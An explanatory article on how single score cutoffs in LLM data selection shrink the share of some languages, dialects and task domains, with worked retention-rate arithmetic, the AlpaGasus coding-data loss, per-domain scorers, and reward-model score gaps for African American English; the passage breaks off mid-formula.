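# How global data selection rules distribute alignment effort across languages, dialects and domains

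## How one cutoff can keep different shares of different groups

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect a far larger pool of data than they train on. They use *selection rules* to decide which items in this pool go into training. Common rules are a minimum quality score, a list of forbidden words, and a filter that drops questions a model already answers easily. Developers often apply such a rule to the whole pool. A *global threshold* is a single cutoff score for every item, whatever its language or subject.

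A global threshold can keep much of the data in one language, dialect or subject domain and very little in another, even though the rule does not refer to any group. The consequences are most direct for *alignment data*, which developers use after a model's basic training to shape how it answers, what it refuses and which of two replies it treats as better. If a rule discards most of the alignment data in Yoruba, for example, the developers have put little alignment effort into Yoruba, even if nobody intended that.

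### From web text to an aligned model

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which a developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from web pages, and adjusts it to better predict the next token. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text, so it may respond to a question with a list of further questions.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting which data went into a model, describes three widely used techniques: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Each uses a different kind of data.

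In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate *example answers*, which are prompts together with good responses. Some of these are safety examples, where the good response is a refusal or a careful reply. Preference tuning uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of two answers to one prompt, with the better one marked by a person or another model. A developer can use the pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores how good an answer is, and then train the assistant to give answers that score highly. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. It also lists two weaknesses of early example-answer data: the people who wrote and labelled it were not representative, and nearly all of it was in English.

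Reinforcement learning needs only prompts. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program or a reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) writes that models learn form from example answers, taste from preference pairs, and judgment from checkable rewards.

Commercial laboratories follow the same outline. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes pretraining, then post-training towards the values in a written constitution, with crowd workers selecting preferred answers. The company also notes that output quality varies by language.

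### Where developers select

Selection happens at each of these stages. The fullest public record is for Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers released the data for each stage and the code that processed it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that they started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filters for spam and adult sites, length, stray symbols, repetition and language (they kept only documents with English text) left 38.8 billion, and removing whole-document duplicates reduced that to 9.8 billion. The team then scored the remaining documents for quality, using a classifier they had trained to distinguish text resembling chatbot conversations and explanations for laypeople from ordinary web text. A *scorer* is any classifier, language model or formula that supplies the score for a selection rule. This one shows how much a "quality" score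 depends on which texts someone chooses as good examples.

For the example answers, the team removed unfinished reasoning, wrong solutions, heavy repetition and requests the model could not fulfill, leaving about 2.27 million items. The preference set has 200,000 prompts. For reinforcement learning, the smaller Olmo 3 model attempted each candidate prompt eight times, and the team dropped prompts the model solved six or more times (more than 62.5% of attempts). About 105,000 prompts remained.

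Other developers select in similar ways. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a reward model that can score and filter preference data, with a selection accuracy of 75% on one widely used dataset. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, filtered one candidate source of prompts, a public set of human preferences, from 84,402 items to 53,502.

A group's share of the data can shrink from one training stage to the next even without a cutoff. In Olmo 3, the multilingual category makes up 4.3% of the example answers (98,597) and 2.0% of the preference prompts (4,078). The reinforcement learning set has no multilingual category, and its new chat prompts from real users are English only. The team built each set by category, so the decline reflects planning and priorities. Counting multilingual data at only one stage would still have given a misleading picture of the whole.

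Web filters run long before alignment, but they still affect it. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, observe that a model generally does well on the kinds of text that are common in its training data. When filters remove much of the text in a language, the base model handles that language less well, and a few million alignment examples have to build on that. Filters also limit which web pages can be turned into alignment data. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, introduced a method that makes example answers directly from raw web documents, but it cannot use pages that an earlier filter discarded. Filters may also affect alignment more directly, since *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of AI in the pretraining text affects how aligned the later model is.

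### Retention rates and shares

Albalak and colleagues break a selection method into a function that gives each item a number and a mechanism that turns the number into a choice, in many cases with a threshold. For a threshold *c*, the *retention rate* of group *g* is the probability that one of its items scores at or above *c*:

r(g) = P(score ≥ c, given that the item belongs to g)

Researchers who study hiring and admissions call this the selection rate. In their terms, as *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) puts it, a group is underrepresented when it has a smaller share of the selection than of the pool. Write p(g) for the group's share of the pool. Its share after selection is then

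p(g) × r(g) ÷ [sum of p(h) × r(h) over all groups h]

The sum in the brackets is the retention rate of the whole pool. A group's share therefore grows if its own retention rate is above that average and shrinks if it is below. If all groups have the same rate, their shares don't change, however strict the cutoff is.

Computing a retention rate requires the discarded items as well as the kept ones, and outsiders seldom have both. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) points out that many models come with public weights but without the filtering pipeline or the rejected data.

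Suppose a pool contains 100,000 items, 95,000 from group A and 5,000 from group B. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 0 for A and −0.5 for B. This gap is modest, since about 31% of B's items still score above A's average.

| Cutoff | Kept from A | Kept from B | B's retention rate relative to A's | B's share of the selection |
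|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95,000 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 0 | 47,500 | 1,543 | 0.62 | 3.1% |
| 1 | about 15,070 | 334 | 0.42 | 2.2% |
| 2 | about 2,160 | 31 | 0.27 | 1.4% |

Stricter cutoffs widen the gap, because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster the further out it goes. Among items that score exactly *c*, the density of B relative to A is e^(−c/2 − 1/8), so each extra point on the cutoff multiplies it by about 0.61. A developer who tightens a filter to raise quality therefore also changes the composition of the data. The same arithmetic holds for subject domains. AlpaGasus, a set of example answers chosen with one quality cutoff, lost coding examples faster than the rest.

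How quickly the gap grows depends on the shape of the score distribution. If the scores had exponential tails, the same difference in means would give the same ratio of retention rates at every high cutoff. Real scores are often whole numbers from 1 to 5, and for those the only safe way to find each group's retention rate is to count how many of its examples pass the cutoff.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) describes the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines, under which the underrepresented group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Group B's selection rate does not meet that standard even at a cutoff of 0.

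Group B's share of the kept data and its count of kept items can change separately. For a fixed amount of training, the share determines how much of the training goes to B, and the count determines how many different B items the model can learn from. In a pool ten times as large, a cutoff of 2 would keep about 310 items from B instead of 31, but B's share would still be 1.4%. Including each of the 31 items seven times would instead raise B's share to about 9% without adding any different items. Ettinger and colleagues repeat their best web text, but note that the benefit drops off rapidly after a handful of repeats. A developer who divides a fixed amount of data between groups in advance has to choose both the share and the number of different items for each group.

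### Three causes of the same gap

The table doesn't show why B scores lower. Suppose that an item is good if its true quality is at least 1, on the same scale as the scores, and that the scorer is accurate for group A.

B's items may simply be worse, for instance because many are poor machine translations. In that case, the 334 items that pass a cutoff of 1 are all the good items B has, and the remedy is to make or find better data. As an example of the scale of such work, *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) created about 2,800 example answers and 5,400 preference pairs and added them to the existing post-training data of an Arabic–English model.

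Alternatively, B's items may be as good as A's, but the scorer takes half a point off each of them, perhaps because their spelling or vocabulary differs from the text its makers used as examples of good writing. The scores are the same as before, but now B has 793 good items and the cutoff discards 459 of them. Emelianov and colleagues describe a similar earlier model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which one group's estimates are divided by a constant that the person selecting doesn't know about. The remedy is to correct the scorer or, if the deduction is the same for every item, to lower B's cutoff by that amount. A separate cutoff for each language, dialect or domain is called a *group threshold*. The web corpus FineWeb2 uses thresholds set separately for each language.

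The scorer may also be unable to tell good items from bad in B, and so give nearly all of them middling scores. Suppose B has the same true quality as A and the same mean score, 0, but half the standard deviation, 0.5. A cutoff of 1 is then two standard deviations above B's mean, so only 114 of B's 5,000 items pass, and they make up 0.75% of the selection. At a cutoff of 2, the expected number is 0.16, so most likely nothing from B passes.

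Emelianov and colleagues proved the general pattern for two groups that have normally distributed scores with equal means. When fewer than half of all items pass, the group with the narrower spread has the lower selection rate. When more than half pass, it has the higher rate, and at exactly half the two rates are equal. In the example, a loose cutoff of −1 would keep 98% of B and 84% of A.

It would be wrong to conclude that a weak scorer always works against the group it handles badly. In the main model of Emelianov and colleagues, the estimate of an item is its true quality plus random noise. The noise widens the spread of scores, so a strict cutoff *favours* the group with the noisier estimates. Bunching appears when the scorer hedges. The best guess of an item's quality, given a noisy estimate, is a weighted average of that estimate and the overall mean, and the weight on the estimate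 is

k = (variance of true quality) ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of the noise)

As the noise grows, k falls towards zero and every item's score approaches the average. The spread of these hedged scores is √k times the spread of true quality, so it is half as wide when k = 1/4, which is when the noise has three times the variance of true quality. A scorer trained to keep its average error small will tend to hedge this way on unfamiliar text. Whether a language model judge does so in a particular dialect has to be checked in its scores.

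Whether equal selection rates raise or lower quality depends on which kind of score is used. Emelianov and colleagues proved that with raw noisy scores, equal rates for both groups raise the average quality of the selection. With hedged scores, a single cutoff already gives the highest expected quality possible with the available information, and it keeps fewer items from the noisy group whenever less than half the pool passes. Equal rates then lower expected quality until somebody improves the scorer.

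Suppose a developer lowers B's cutoff from 1 to 0.5 without knowing the cause. In all three situations, this keeps 793 of B's items, or 16%, the same share as for A.

| Situation in group B | Good items in B | Kept at cutoff 1 | Good among them | Kept at cutoff 0.5 | Good among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items are worse | 334 | 334 | 334 | 793 | 334 |
| Scorer deducts half a point | 793 | 334 | 334 | 793 | 793 |
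| Scorer bunches its scores | 793 | 114 | 66 | 793 | 312 |

The lower cutoff fully corrects for the half-point deduction. Where B's items are worse, it adds 459 items, none of them good. Where the scores are bunched, it admits more good items than before, but most of the items it admits are below standard. In that case B needs a scorer that works on its text, for example one trained on ratings by people who know the language or dialect.

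The spread of the scores can reveal bunching, but the scores cannot distinguish worse items from a steady deduction, because both produce identical numbers. To tell them apart, a developer needs people who know group B to rate a sample of its items, including rejected ones, and can then compare their ratings with the scores. Real pools will often have a mixture of causes, so a developer may need to combine remedies.

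### Filters in series

Albalak and colleagues note that developers often apply several selection methods in sequence, each to the output of the one before, so the retention rates multiply. If five filters each keep 80% of group A, about 33% of A remains (0.8⁵). If each keeps 60% of group B, about 8% of B remains. At any single filter, B's retention rate is three quarters of A's, which may not alarm anyone who inspects that filter alone. After five filters, A's overall rate is more than four times B's. If B began as 5% of the pool and A was the rest, B ends as 1.2%.

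The share of a pool that survives a series of filters is the product of the rates at which each filter keeps the items that reach it. If the filters tend to reject the same items, the later ones have less left to remove, and multiplying the rates each would have on the unfiltered pool overstates the loss. The Olmo 3 counts give rates for the documents that reached each step. The first round of web filters kept 15% of the documents, exact deduplication kept 33% of those, and near-duplicate removal kept 77% of the remainder, leaving 3.9% of the original pool.

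Because the filters' retention rates multiply, fixing one stage also has a limited effect. If a developer gives B its own threshold at the fifth filter, keeping 80% of it instead of 60%, B's overall retention rate rises from 8% to 10%. Even if B skipped the fifth filter entirely, only 13% of it would remain, compared with 33% of A after all five filters.

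## AlpaGasus: one quality cutoff on instruction data

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied one quality cutoff to Alpaca, a popular set of 52,002 instructions with answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Many of the answers were wrong or irrelevant. The researchers asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 5. After looking at the distribution of the ratings, they set the cutoff at 4.5 and kept the 9,229 examples that reached it, less than a fifth of the set.

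The team then trained the same LLaMA base models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (7B and 13B), on each set. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 730 prompts from four test collections. At both sizes, the model trained on the smaller, filtered set did better on all four. Three people also compared the 13B models on 160 of the prompts. By majority vote, the filtered model won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33. It also beat a model trained on about 9,000 randomly chosen examples, so the gain came from which examples the team kept and not just from having fewer of them.

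This doesn't show that ChatGPT's ratings are an especially good guide to quality. In 2024, *Long Is More for Alignment* reported that simply training on the 1,000 examples with the longest answers produced better models than the AlpaGasus method, as judged by GPT-4 and PaLM-2.

### The loss of coding examples

One of the four test collections sorts its prompts by skill. On it, the filtered 7B model matched or beat the original on 22 of 29 skills but showed no advantage on the other seven, which included coding. To find out why, Chen and colleagues counted the training examples that mention Python, Java, C++ or C#. The filter had cut these from 718 to 85, removing 88.16% of them, compared with 82.25% of the whole set. They attributed the weaker coding to this disproportionate cut and recommended keeping training data balanced across categories.

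| | All examples | Coding examples | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 52,002 | 718 | 1.4% |
| After the filter | 9,229 | 85 | 0.9% |
| If coding had lost examples at the average rate | 9,229 | about 127 | 1.4% |

The filter kept 11.8% of coding examples and 17.7% of examples overall, although the two removal rates look similar. A coding example was about two thirds as likely to be kept as the average example, which would fail the four-fifths rule. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the filter had treated coding like everything else, it would have kept around 127 coding examples, give or take about 10, but it kept 85.

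However, the unequal rate accounts for only those 42 of the 633 examples that coding lost. About 591 would have been removed even at the average rate. If a shortage of examples did weaken the model's coding, the strictness of the cutoff caused most of that shortage. The other skills also lost more than 80% of their examples, and most did not get worse. The paper's explanation therefore works only if coding depends more on the number of examples than other skills do, or if the last few dozen examples matter a great deal.

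### Did the lost examples make the model worse at coding?

The team did not put the missing coding examples back and train again, which would have been the direct test. They did run two relevant standard benchmarks: HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

| Benchmark and model | 9,000 random examples | 9,229 filtered examples | All 52,002 examples |
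|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 7B | 11.59 | 12.20 | 11.69 |
| HumanEval, 13B | 15.24 | 15.86 | 15.74 |
| MMLU, 7B | 36.93 | 38.78 | 40.86 |
| MMLU, 13B | 44.98 | 46.12 | 47.89 |

The models trained on filtered data scored slightly higher than the originals on HumanEval, but the differences amount to at most one problem (0.61 points), so coding ability was probably about the same. The evidence for a weakness in coding comes from GPT-4's judgments of a few answers, since the test set sorted by skill has only 218 prompts for 29 skills.

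The random set approximates the missing experiment. It is about as large as the filtered set and would contain about 127 coding examples on average. Models trained on it solved no more programming problems than those trained on the filtered set. The random set also has worse examples of every other kind, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra coding examples, but it doesn't support the idea that 42 more of them would have helped.

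MMLU scores drop more clearly, by about two points at both sizes. The filtered sets still beat the random ones, so the drop probably comes from having far fewer examples, not from which examples the filter chose.

The keyword count is also a rough measure of the coding data. It misses SQL queries and programs whose language isn't named, and a search for "Java" also finds JavaScript. AlpaGasus did not have programmers rate the rejected examples, so it is unclear whether Alpaca's code was worse than its other answers or ChatGPT just gave code lower marks.

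ChatGPT rated answers in half-point steps, and roughly 30,000 examples, more than half of Alpaca, got a 4.0, half a point below the cutoff of 4.5. A cutoff of 4.0 would have kept about 39,000 examples. In the sample ratings that Chen and colleagues published, ChatGPT was rating accuracy, but it criticized the answers with a 4.0 for too little detail and found no errors in them. The cutoff could therefore remove many correct answers of a kind that is usually brief. But the two-word translation "Good luck" got a 5, so brevity did not always lower the rating.

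Fu, Hamman and Dutta (2025), in *T-SHIRT*, criticize fixed cutoffs for a related reason. They studied a different score, instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which compares how predictable an answer is with and without its instruction. In one example, replacing "average" with "mean" in a request for the average of four numbers made the score drop sharply. If a synonym can push an item below a cutoff, the usual vocabulary of a dialect or profession might do the same to many items, but Fu and colleagues did not test this.

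### A different scorer for each kind of task

Later methods try to judge each kind of example by suitable standards. Mirza, Weber and Küch (2025) introduced one such method, now known as LASER, in *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy*. It first sorts instructions into seven types: mathematics, coding, text generation, logical reasoning, brainstorming, factual questions and extracting information from a passage. The sorting matters because a dataset can contain more of one type than its source suggests. Mirza and colleagues found that coding made up nearly 30% of ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that earlier researchers had treated as general chat.

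For mathematics, a specialized model checks each step of a solution, and the solution gets the score of its weakest step. For code, a model reviews the answer and suggests a revision. Smaller revisions give higher scores, and LASER halves the score if the model judges the code incorrect. For text generation and brainstorming, the score reflects how many of the user's explicit requirements the answer meets. The other three types share a general-purpose scorer. LASER puts all the scores on a common scale, combines them with an estimate of difficulty, and picks a set number of examples from each type.

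Even a dedicated scorer can be weak. In a test on 1,000 programming answers, the code reviewer judged correctness accurately 70% of the time, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.41 with actual correctness. It is also unclear whether selection should favour harder examples, as LASER does. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) found that harder examples tended to help a model less with related ones.

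Across five base models and 13 benchmarks, 100,000 examples chosen by the full LASER method gave better average results than the entire pool of 707,000. Picking the examples with the highest combined scores, without set numbers per type, did less well than the full method. But the full method also groups similar examples and draws from each group to ensure variety, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from balance between types.

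Mirza and colleagues also tried a lopsided pool, in which two of the seven types made up nearly all the data. LASER rebalanced the types in its selection of 25,000 examples, but the resulting model was no better than one trained on a random selection. One possible reason is that balancing the types meant including weaker examples from those with few to choose from. They tested only one kind of imbalance and warn against reading too much into the result.

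Ratings on a fixed scale remain in use. *OmniEdu* (2026), which describes a family of open models for education, used GPT-5.6-Terra to rate examples from 1 to 5 on criteria that vary by task. Problem-solving data is rated separately on the validity of the problem, the correctness of the answer, the reasoning, completeness, relevance and clarity. An example must score at least 3 on every applicable criterion and at least 4 on critical ones such as correctness. A task with more criteria can therefore lose more of its examples. If 95% of examples passed each criterion independently, about 86% would pass three criteria and 74% would pass six.

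Other developers adjust the selection to each domain. *Infinity Instruct* (2025) compared a model trained on its data with a stronger one, and loosened the selection criteria for tasks where the first model lagged. *InstructDiff* (2026) selects within one domain at a time. A model trained on the fifth of a coding dataset chosen by its method averaged 45.1 on coding benchmarks, compared with 43.0 for one trained on the whole set. Cutting most of the coding examples therefore need not harm a model's coding, if the selection method works well on code.

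### Larger pools and the role of balance

The AlpaGasus experiment was small compared with the training of deployed models, which often learn from hundreds of thousands or millions of examples. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million. They compared several scorers with random selection, but did not test ratings like ChatGPT's.

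Two of the methods use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. One picks the examples with the highest values and the other picks those with middling values. Another method uses IFD. The remaining three start from a few sample questions for each target task and pick the training examples most similar to them. Two of these, GTR and NV, use separate models that turn text into vectors. The third, RDS+, uses the internal activations of a language model, normally the one about to be trained.

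The table shows the scores when each method was used to select about 326,000 examples from the largest pool. Tülu 2 is a mixture of the same size that people put together.

| Method | Coding | Maths | Knowledge | Reasoning | Reading | Multilingual questions | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.7 | 18.0 | 52.2 | 44.5 | 81.5 | 55.3 | 33.9 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced by source | 32.2 | 21.8 | 51.5 | 45.1 | 87.9 | 50.7 | 43.2 | 47.5 |
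| Highest perplexity | 21.6 | 10.5 | 49.1 | 39.4 | 80.3 | 49.4 | 5.6 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 20.3 | 13.3 | 53.1 | 42.8 | 86.2 | 52.4 | 20.7 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 27.7 | 21.8 | 45.7 | 41.2 | 17.0 | 39.5 | 57.4 | 35.7 |
| Similarity (NV) | 30.4 | 28.7 | 50.6 | 44.4 | 89.1 | 56.0 | 17.9 | 45.3 |
| Similarity (GTR) | 30.4 | 32.8 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 88.4 | 54.4 | 35.7 | 48.0 |
| Tülu 2 (chosen by people) | 33.1 | 22.7 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 86.9 | 54.0 | 54.4 | 49.5 |
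| RDS+ | 35.1 | 35.2 | 50.2 | 44.7 | 89.0 | 56.3 | 45.6 | 50.9 |

Four of the six automatic methods did worse than a random selection balanced by source. Balance explains part of this pattern. Two collections, Open Orca and FLAN, make up 94% of the pool, while the dedicated coding collection has 20,022 examples, or 0.3%. A plain random selection would include about 1,100 of those. A balanced one, which takes equal numbers from each source until the small ones run out, would include them all, and coding would make up about 6% of the selection. The coding score was 6.5 points higher with balancing, but the score for multilingual questions was 4.6 points lower. The earlier Tülu 2 dataset was put together in a similar way, with nearly every example from the coding collection but less than 1% of Open Orca.

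The weak methods also strongly favoured particular sources. IFD chose many ShareGPT conversations, and its model did best at chat but very badly at reading. Selecting for high perplexity favoured FLAN, and its model's chat performance collapsed. Imbalance between sources could explain these results, but Ivison and colleagues did not make either method draw evenly from all sources, so we can't rule out that the scorers also chose poor examples within each source. Balance also can't explain why RDS+ beat balanced random selection by 3.4 points on average.

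In a second pool, more than half of which was mathematics, balancing by source raised the coding score from 76.4 to 87.2 but lowered the maths score from 81.2 to 76.0. Neither change was visible in the average, which rose only from 74.6 to 74.7.

RDS+ can also neglect a domain if the sample questions leave it out. On the second pool, the team used only questions from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts. The chat score rose to 84.5, the highest in that comparison, but the score for multilingual questions fell to 49.4, compared with 71.1 for random selection.

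The most direct evidence on a shared scale comes from a comparison that held the scorer, pool and number of examples fixed. RDS+ gives each training example a similarity score for every target task. When the researchers averaged these scores and selected the highest, the resulting model averaged 47.9. When they instead picked the best remaining example for each task in turn, the model averaged 50.9. The same change raised the GTR method's average from 44.9 to 48.0. Similarity scores were higher for maths than for chat, so averaging tended to favour examples that suited maths over those that suited chat. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) addresses the same problem for scores that estimate how much each training example would help on a set of test questions. It rescales the scores to make them comparable across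 questions, then favours examples for the tasks that the selection has served least so far.

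## Reward models that score African American English differently

AlpaGasus took its scores from ChatGPT, but a developer can also take them from a reward model. Developers use reward models to guide reinforcement learning, filter data and pick the best of several answers, as Fein, Lamparth and colleagues note in *One Bias After Another* (2026). If a reward model gives lower scores to one dialect, filtering data and picking the best answer can both discard more of that dialect.

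Most of the evidence concerns African American English, a variety that many Black Americans use. Researchers also call it African American Language or African American Vernacular English. Its grammar follows consistent rules that differ from those of mainstream American English. For example, speakers can leave out "is" and the possessive "s", as in "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

### Picking the best answer and applying a cutoff

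Under one selection rule, a developer has a model write several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward score. Fein and colleagues tested this with 64 answers per prompt. Under the other rule, the developer applies a global threshold to the reward scores of a whole pool of prompts and answers.

A dialect gap in reward scores can change which items pass a cutoff applied across prompts without changing which answer is chosen for each prompt. Suppose a reward model takes half a point off every answer when the prompt is in African American English. The highest-scoring answer to each prompt stays the same, but the cutoff discards more of the items with prompts in the dialect.

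The gap also changes which answer wins when the candidates are in different dialects. Suppose the answers are equally good on average, their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores those in African American English 0.5 lower. With one answer in each dialect, the African American English answer wins 36% of the time instead of 50%. With 32 answers in each, an African American English answer wins only about 23% of the time, because the same deduction matters more at high scores, as it does with strict cutoffs.

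### What paired texts show

Researchers separate dialect from quality by comparing two versions of the same text. The method comes from matched-guise experiments in sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in different dialects or languages and rate the speakers. Researchers score both versions with a reward model and subtract one score from the other. If both versions mean the same thing, a consistent difference must come from how the text is written.

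Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models this way. They removed the items with code from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer, which left 1,843 items. They then translated the prompts and answers into African American English, using ten rules that changed the grammar and ten that respelled words to reflect pronunciation.

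A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher. The 17 models were right about 78% of the time on average on the original texts, and about 4 percentage points less often on the translated texts. All 17 did worse on the translated texts, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

Some of the errors concerned safety. When the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal above the answer "1234", but scored "1234" higher in the translated version. The translation rules had changed the refusal, which now mentioned "deh owner of deh device", but not "1234". Similarly, another model scored the wrong but unaltered answer "22.5" above "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." So some of the lost accuracy may come from the rules altering long answers more than short ones, not from a failure to recognize good answers in the dialect.

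Mire and colleagues also compared the two versions' scores directly. They reported effect sizes for paired texts, which are usually the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. In the table, positive numbers mean the mainstream version scored higher.

| Comparison | Range across the 17 models | Average | Models that scored mainstream English significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|
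| Rule-translated pairs | 0.44 to 1.03 | 0.68 | 17 |
| Human-written pairs | −0.65 to 0.34 | −0.07 | 6 |
| Answers to prompts in African American English (rule-translated) | 0.34 to 0.85 | 0.57 | 17 |
| Answers to prompts in mainstream English (rule-translated) | 0.39 to 0.96 | 0.62 | 17 |

The last two rows show whether reward models favour answers in the dialect of the prompt. When the prompt was in mainstream English, all 17 models gave higher scores to mainstream answers. They did the same when the prompt was in African American English, and the gap was only slightly smaller. A developer who used one of these models to pick the best of several answers would tend to steer the conversation towards mainstream English, whichever dialect the user wrote in.

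### Why human-written pairs gave a different result

Mire and colleagues compared reward model scores on 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets in African American English that people had rewritten in mainstream English. Nine of the 17 models scored the African American English version significantly higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no clear difference.

One likely reason is that the respelling rules produced odd text. In an earlier validation of the rules, linguistics students who spoke African American English rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The respellings in the reward model test included "uploat" for "upload" and "abat" for "about". A reward model that penalizes spelling mistakes would give these lower scores even if it scored real African American English fairly.

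A dialect classifier also supports this explanation. The better answers in RewardBench had an average African American English score of 0.06 before translation and 0.10 after, while the human-written texts in the dialect averaged 0.39. So the reward models penalized the translated answers much more than the human-written texts, which showed more signs of the dialect. However, the classifier was trained on tweets, so it may miss dialect features in long, formal answers.

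The direction of translation also differed, from mainstream English into the dialect for RewardBench and from the dialect into mainstream English for the tweets. If translation makes text a little less natural, it would have lowered the mainstream scores for the tweets. The tweets also weren't answers to anything, so the researchers scored them with an empty prompt, unlike the data reward models normally score. The large gap on translated text probably exaggerates the bias against the dialect, but the mixed result on tweets isn't good evidence that the bias is absent. A better test would use answers that speakers of African American English had written to real prompts.

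Synthetic dialect can also understate a bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites earlier research in which synthetic text underestimated the effect of the real dialect. It therefore starts from 17,479 real tweets, which a Gemini model translated into mainstream English and back. All six language models tested assigned higher probability to mainstream continuations, even after text in African American English. But a language model wrote the mainstream versions, and such text may be especially predictable to other language models.

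A model may label a tweet's sentiment differently in mainstream English because the translation changed the tweet's meaning. To check for this, the researchers used the back-translations to repeat the count with only tweets that kept their label after translation there and back, and whose back-translation sounded natural to native speakers. With this restriction, the share of tweets that Gemma 3, one of the models, labeled the same in both dialects rose from 85% to 87%. Translation errors therefore do not seem to explain most of the inconsistency.

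Mire and colleagues did not include a comparison with mainstream English containing a similar number of misspellings. Many changes in wording unrelated to dialect affect reward model scores. Fein and colleagues found that accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty. They also found that scores correlate weakly with how typical an answer is of particular language models. Since language models seldom write in African American English, this correlation could put the dialect at a disadvantage, though Fein and colleagues did not test that.

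Mire and colleagues suggest that reward models are trained on too little African American English. In the preference data they could identify, the classifier's average score for the dialect was between 0.05 and 0.08. These scores are consistent with their explanation but can't test it, because no model was trained on data with much more of the dialect.

### Gaps that change direction

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested ten newer reward models on 1,200 reasoning problems. Speakers of African American English, rather than a rule-based system, rewrote the problems in the dialect. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once with the original problem and once with the rewritten version.

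Of the ten models, five gave significantly higher scores when the problem was in mainstream English, and three when it was in African American English. Dividing Yang's test statistics by the square root of the number of problems gives paired effect sizes of up to 0.42 in favour of mainstream English and 0.31 in favour of African American English. These are smaller than the effects on rule-translated text in the earlier study, but that study also changed the dialect of the answers.

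The direction of the score gap depended on the task. On average, the ten models scored programming problems 0.43 points higher in mainstream English, but scored logic problems 0.08 points higher and planning problems 0.14 points higher in African American English. Mathematics showed no significant gap. Some reward models use a much wider range of scores than others, so these averages mainly reflect the models with wide ranges. Still, a single correction for the whole dialect would be wrong for at least some tasks.

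The direction of the gap also changed with the training stage of the underlying model. The Allen Institute for AI built two of the reward models on versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The one built on the base version scored mainstream English 0.41 points higher than African American English, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version scored African American English 0.19 points higher. A developer who checks a reward model for a dialect gap therefore has to check again after changing the underlying model.

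Yang also used the reward models to score single words and word fragments as answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and a close variant of it. Fragments found only in the African American English texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored about 0.24 standard deviations higher than those found only in mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The reward models evidently don't penalize every dialect word. However, the two lists differ in meaning as well as dialect, and "Calculate" doesn't suit the question in any dialect. The result for whole problems is more relevant to data selection.

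Part of the gap may come from earlier training. Yang found that nine base models gave the tokens of the African American English problems only about 57% of the probability they gave those in the mainstream versions (a difference in loss of 0.56). A filter that removes unpredictable text would therefore tend to remove this dialect, and filters on web text can too. Yang also compared gradients, the changes that training on a text would make to a model. The gradients for the two dialect versions of a problem had a similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for unrelated problems in mainstream English. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters had about the same effect as changing the dialect.

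### How a lower score would change the selection

Suppose a developer sets a score cutoff that keeps the top 10% of mainstream English items. Suppose also that scores in both dialects follow bell curves with the same spread, but African American English items, which make up 5% of the pool, score lower by a fixed amount. The result is as follows.

| Hypothetical shift, in standard deviations of the scores | Dialect items kept | Retention rate relative to mainstream English | Dialect's share of the selection |
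|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| 0.1 | 8.4% | 0.84 | 4.2% |
| 0.25 | 6.3% | 0.63 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.7% | 0.37 | 1.9% |

A shift of 0.25 would already fail the four-fifths rule, though most people would struggle to notice it in individual scores.

The effect sizes from the two studies can't be put into the first column, because they use a different unit. The table measures the shift against the spread of scores between different items. A paired effect size measures it against the spread of the *differences* between two versions of one item. If both dialects have the same spread of scores, the conversion is

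shift = paired effect size × √(2(1 − ρ))

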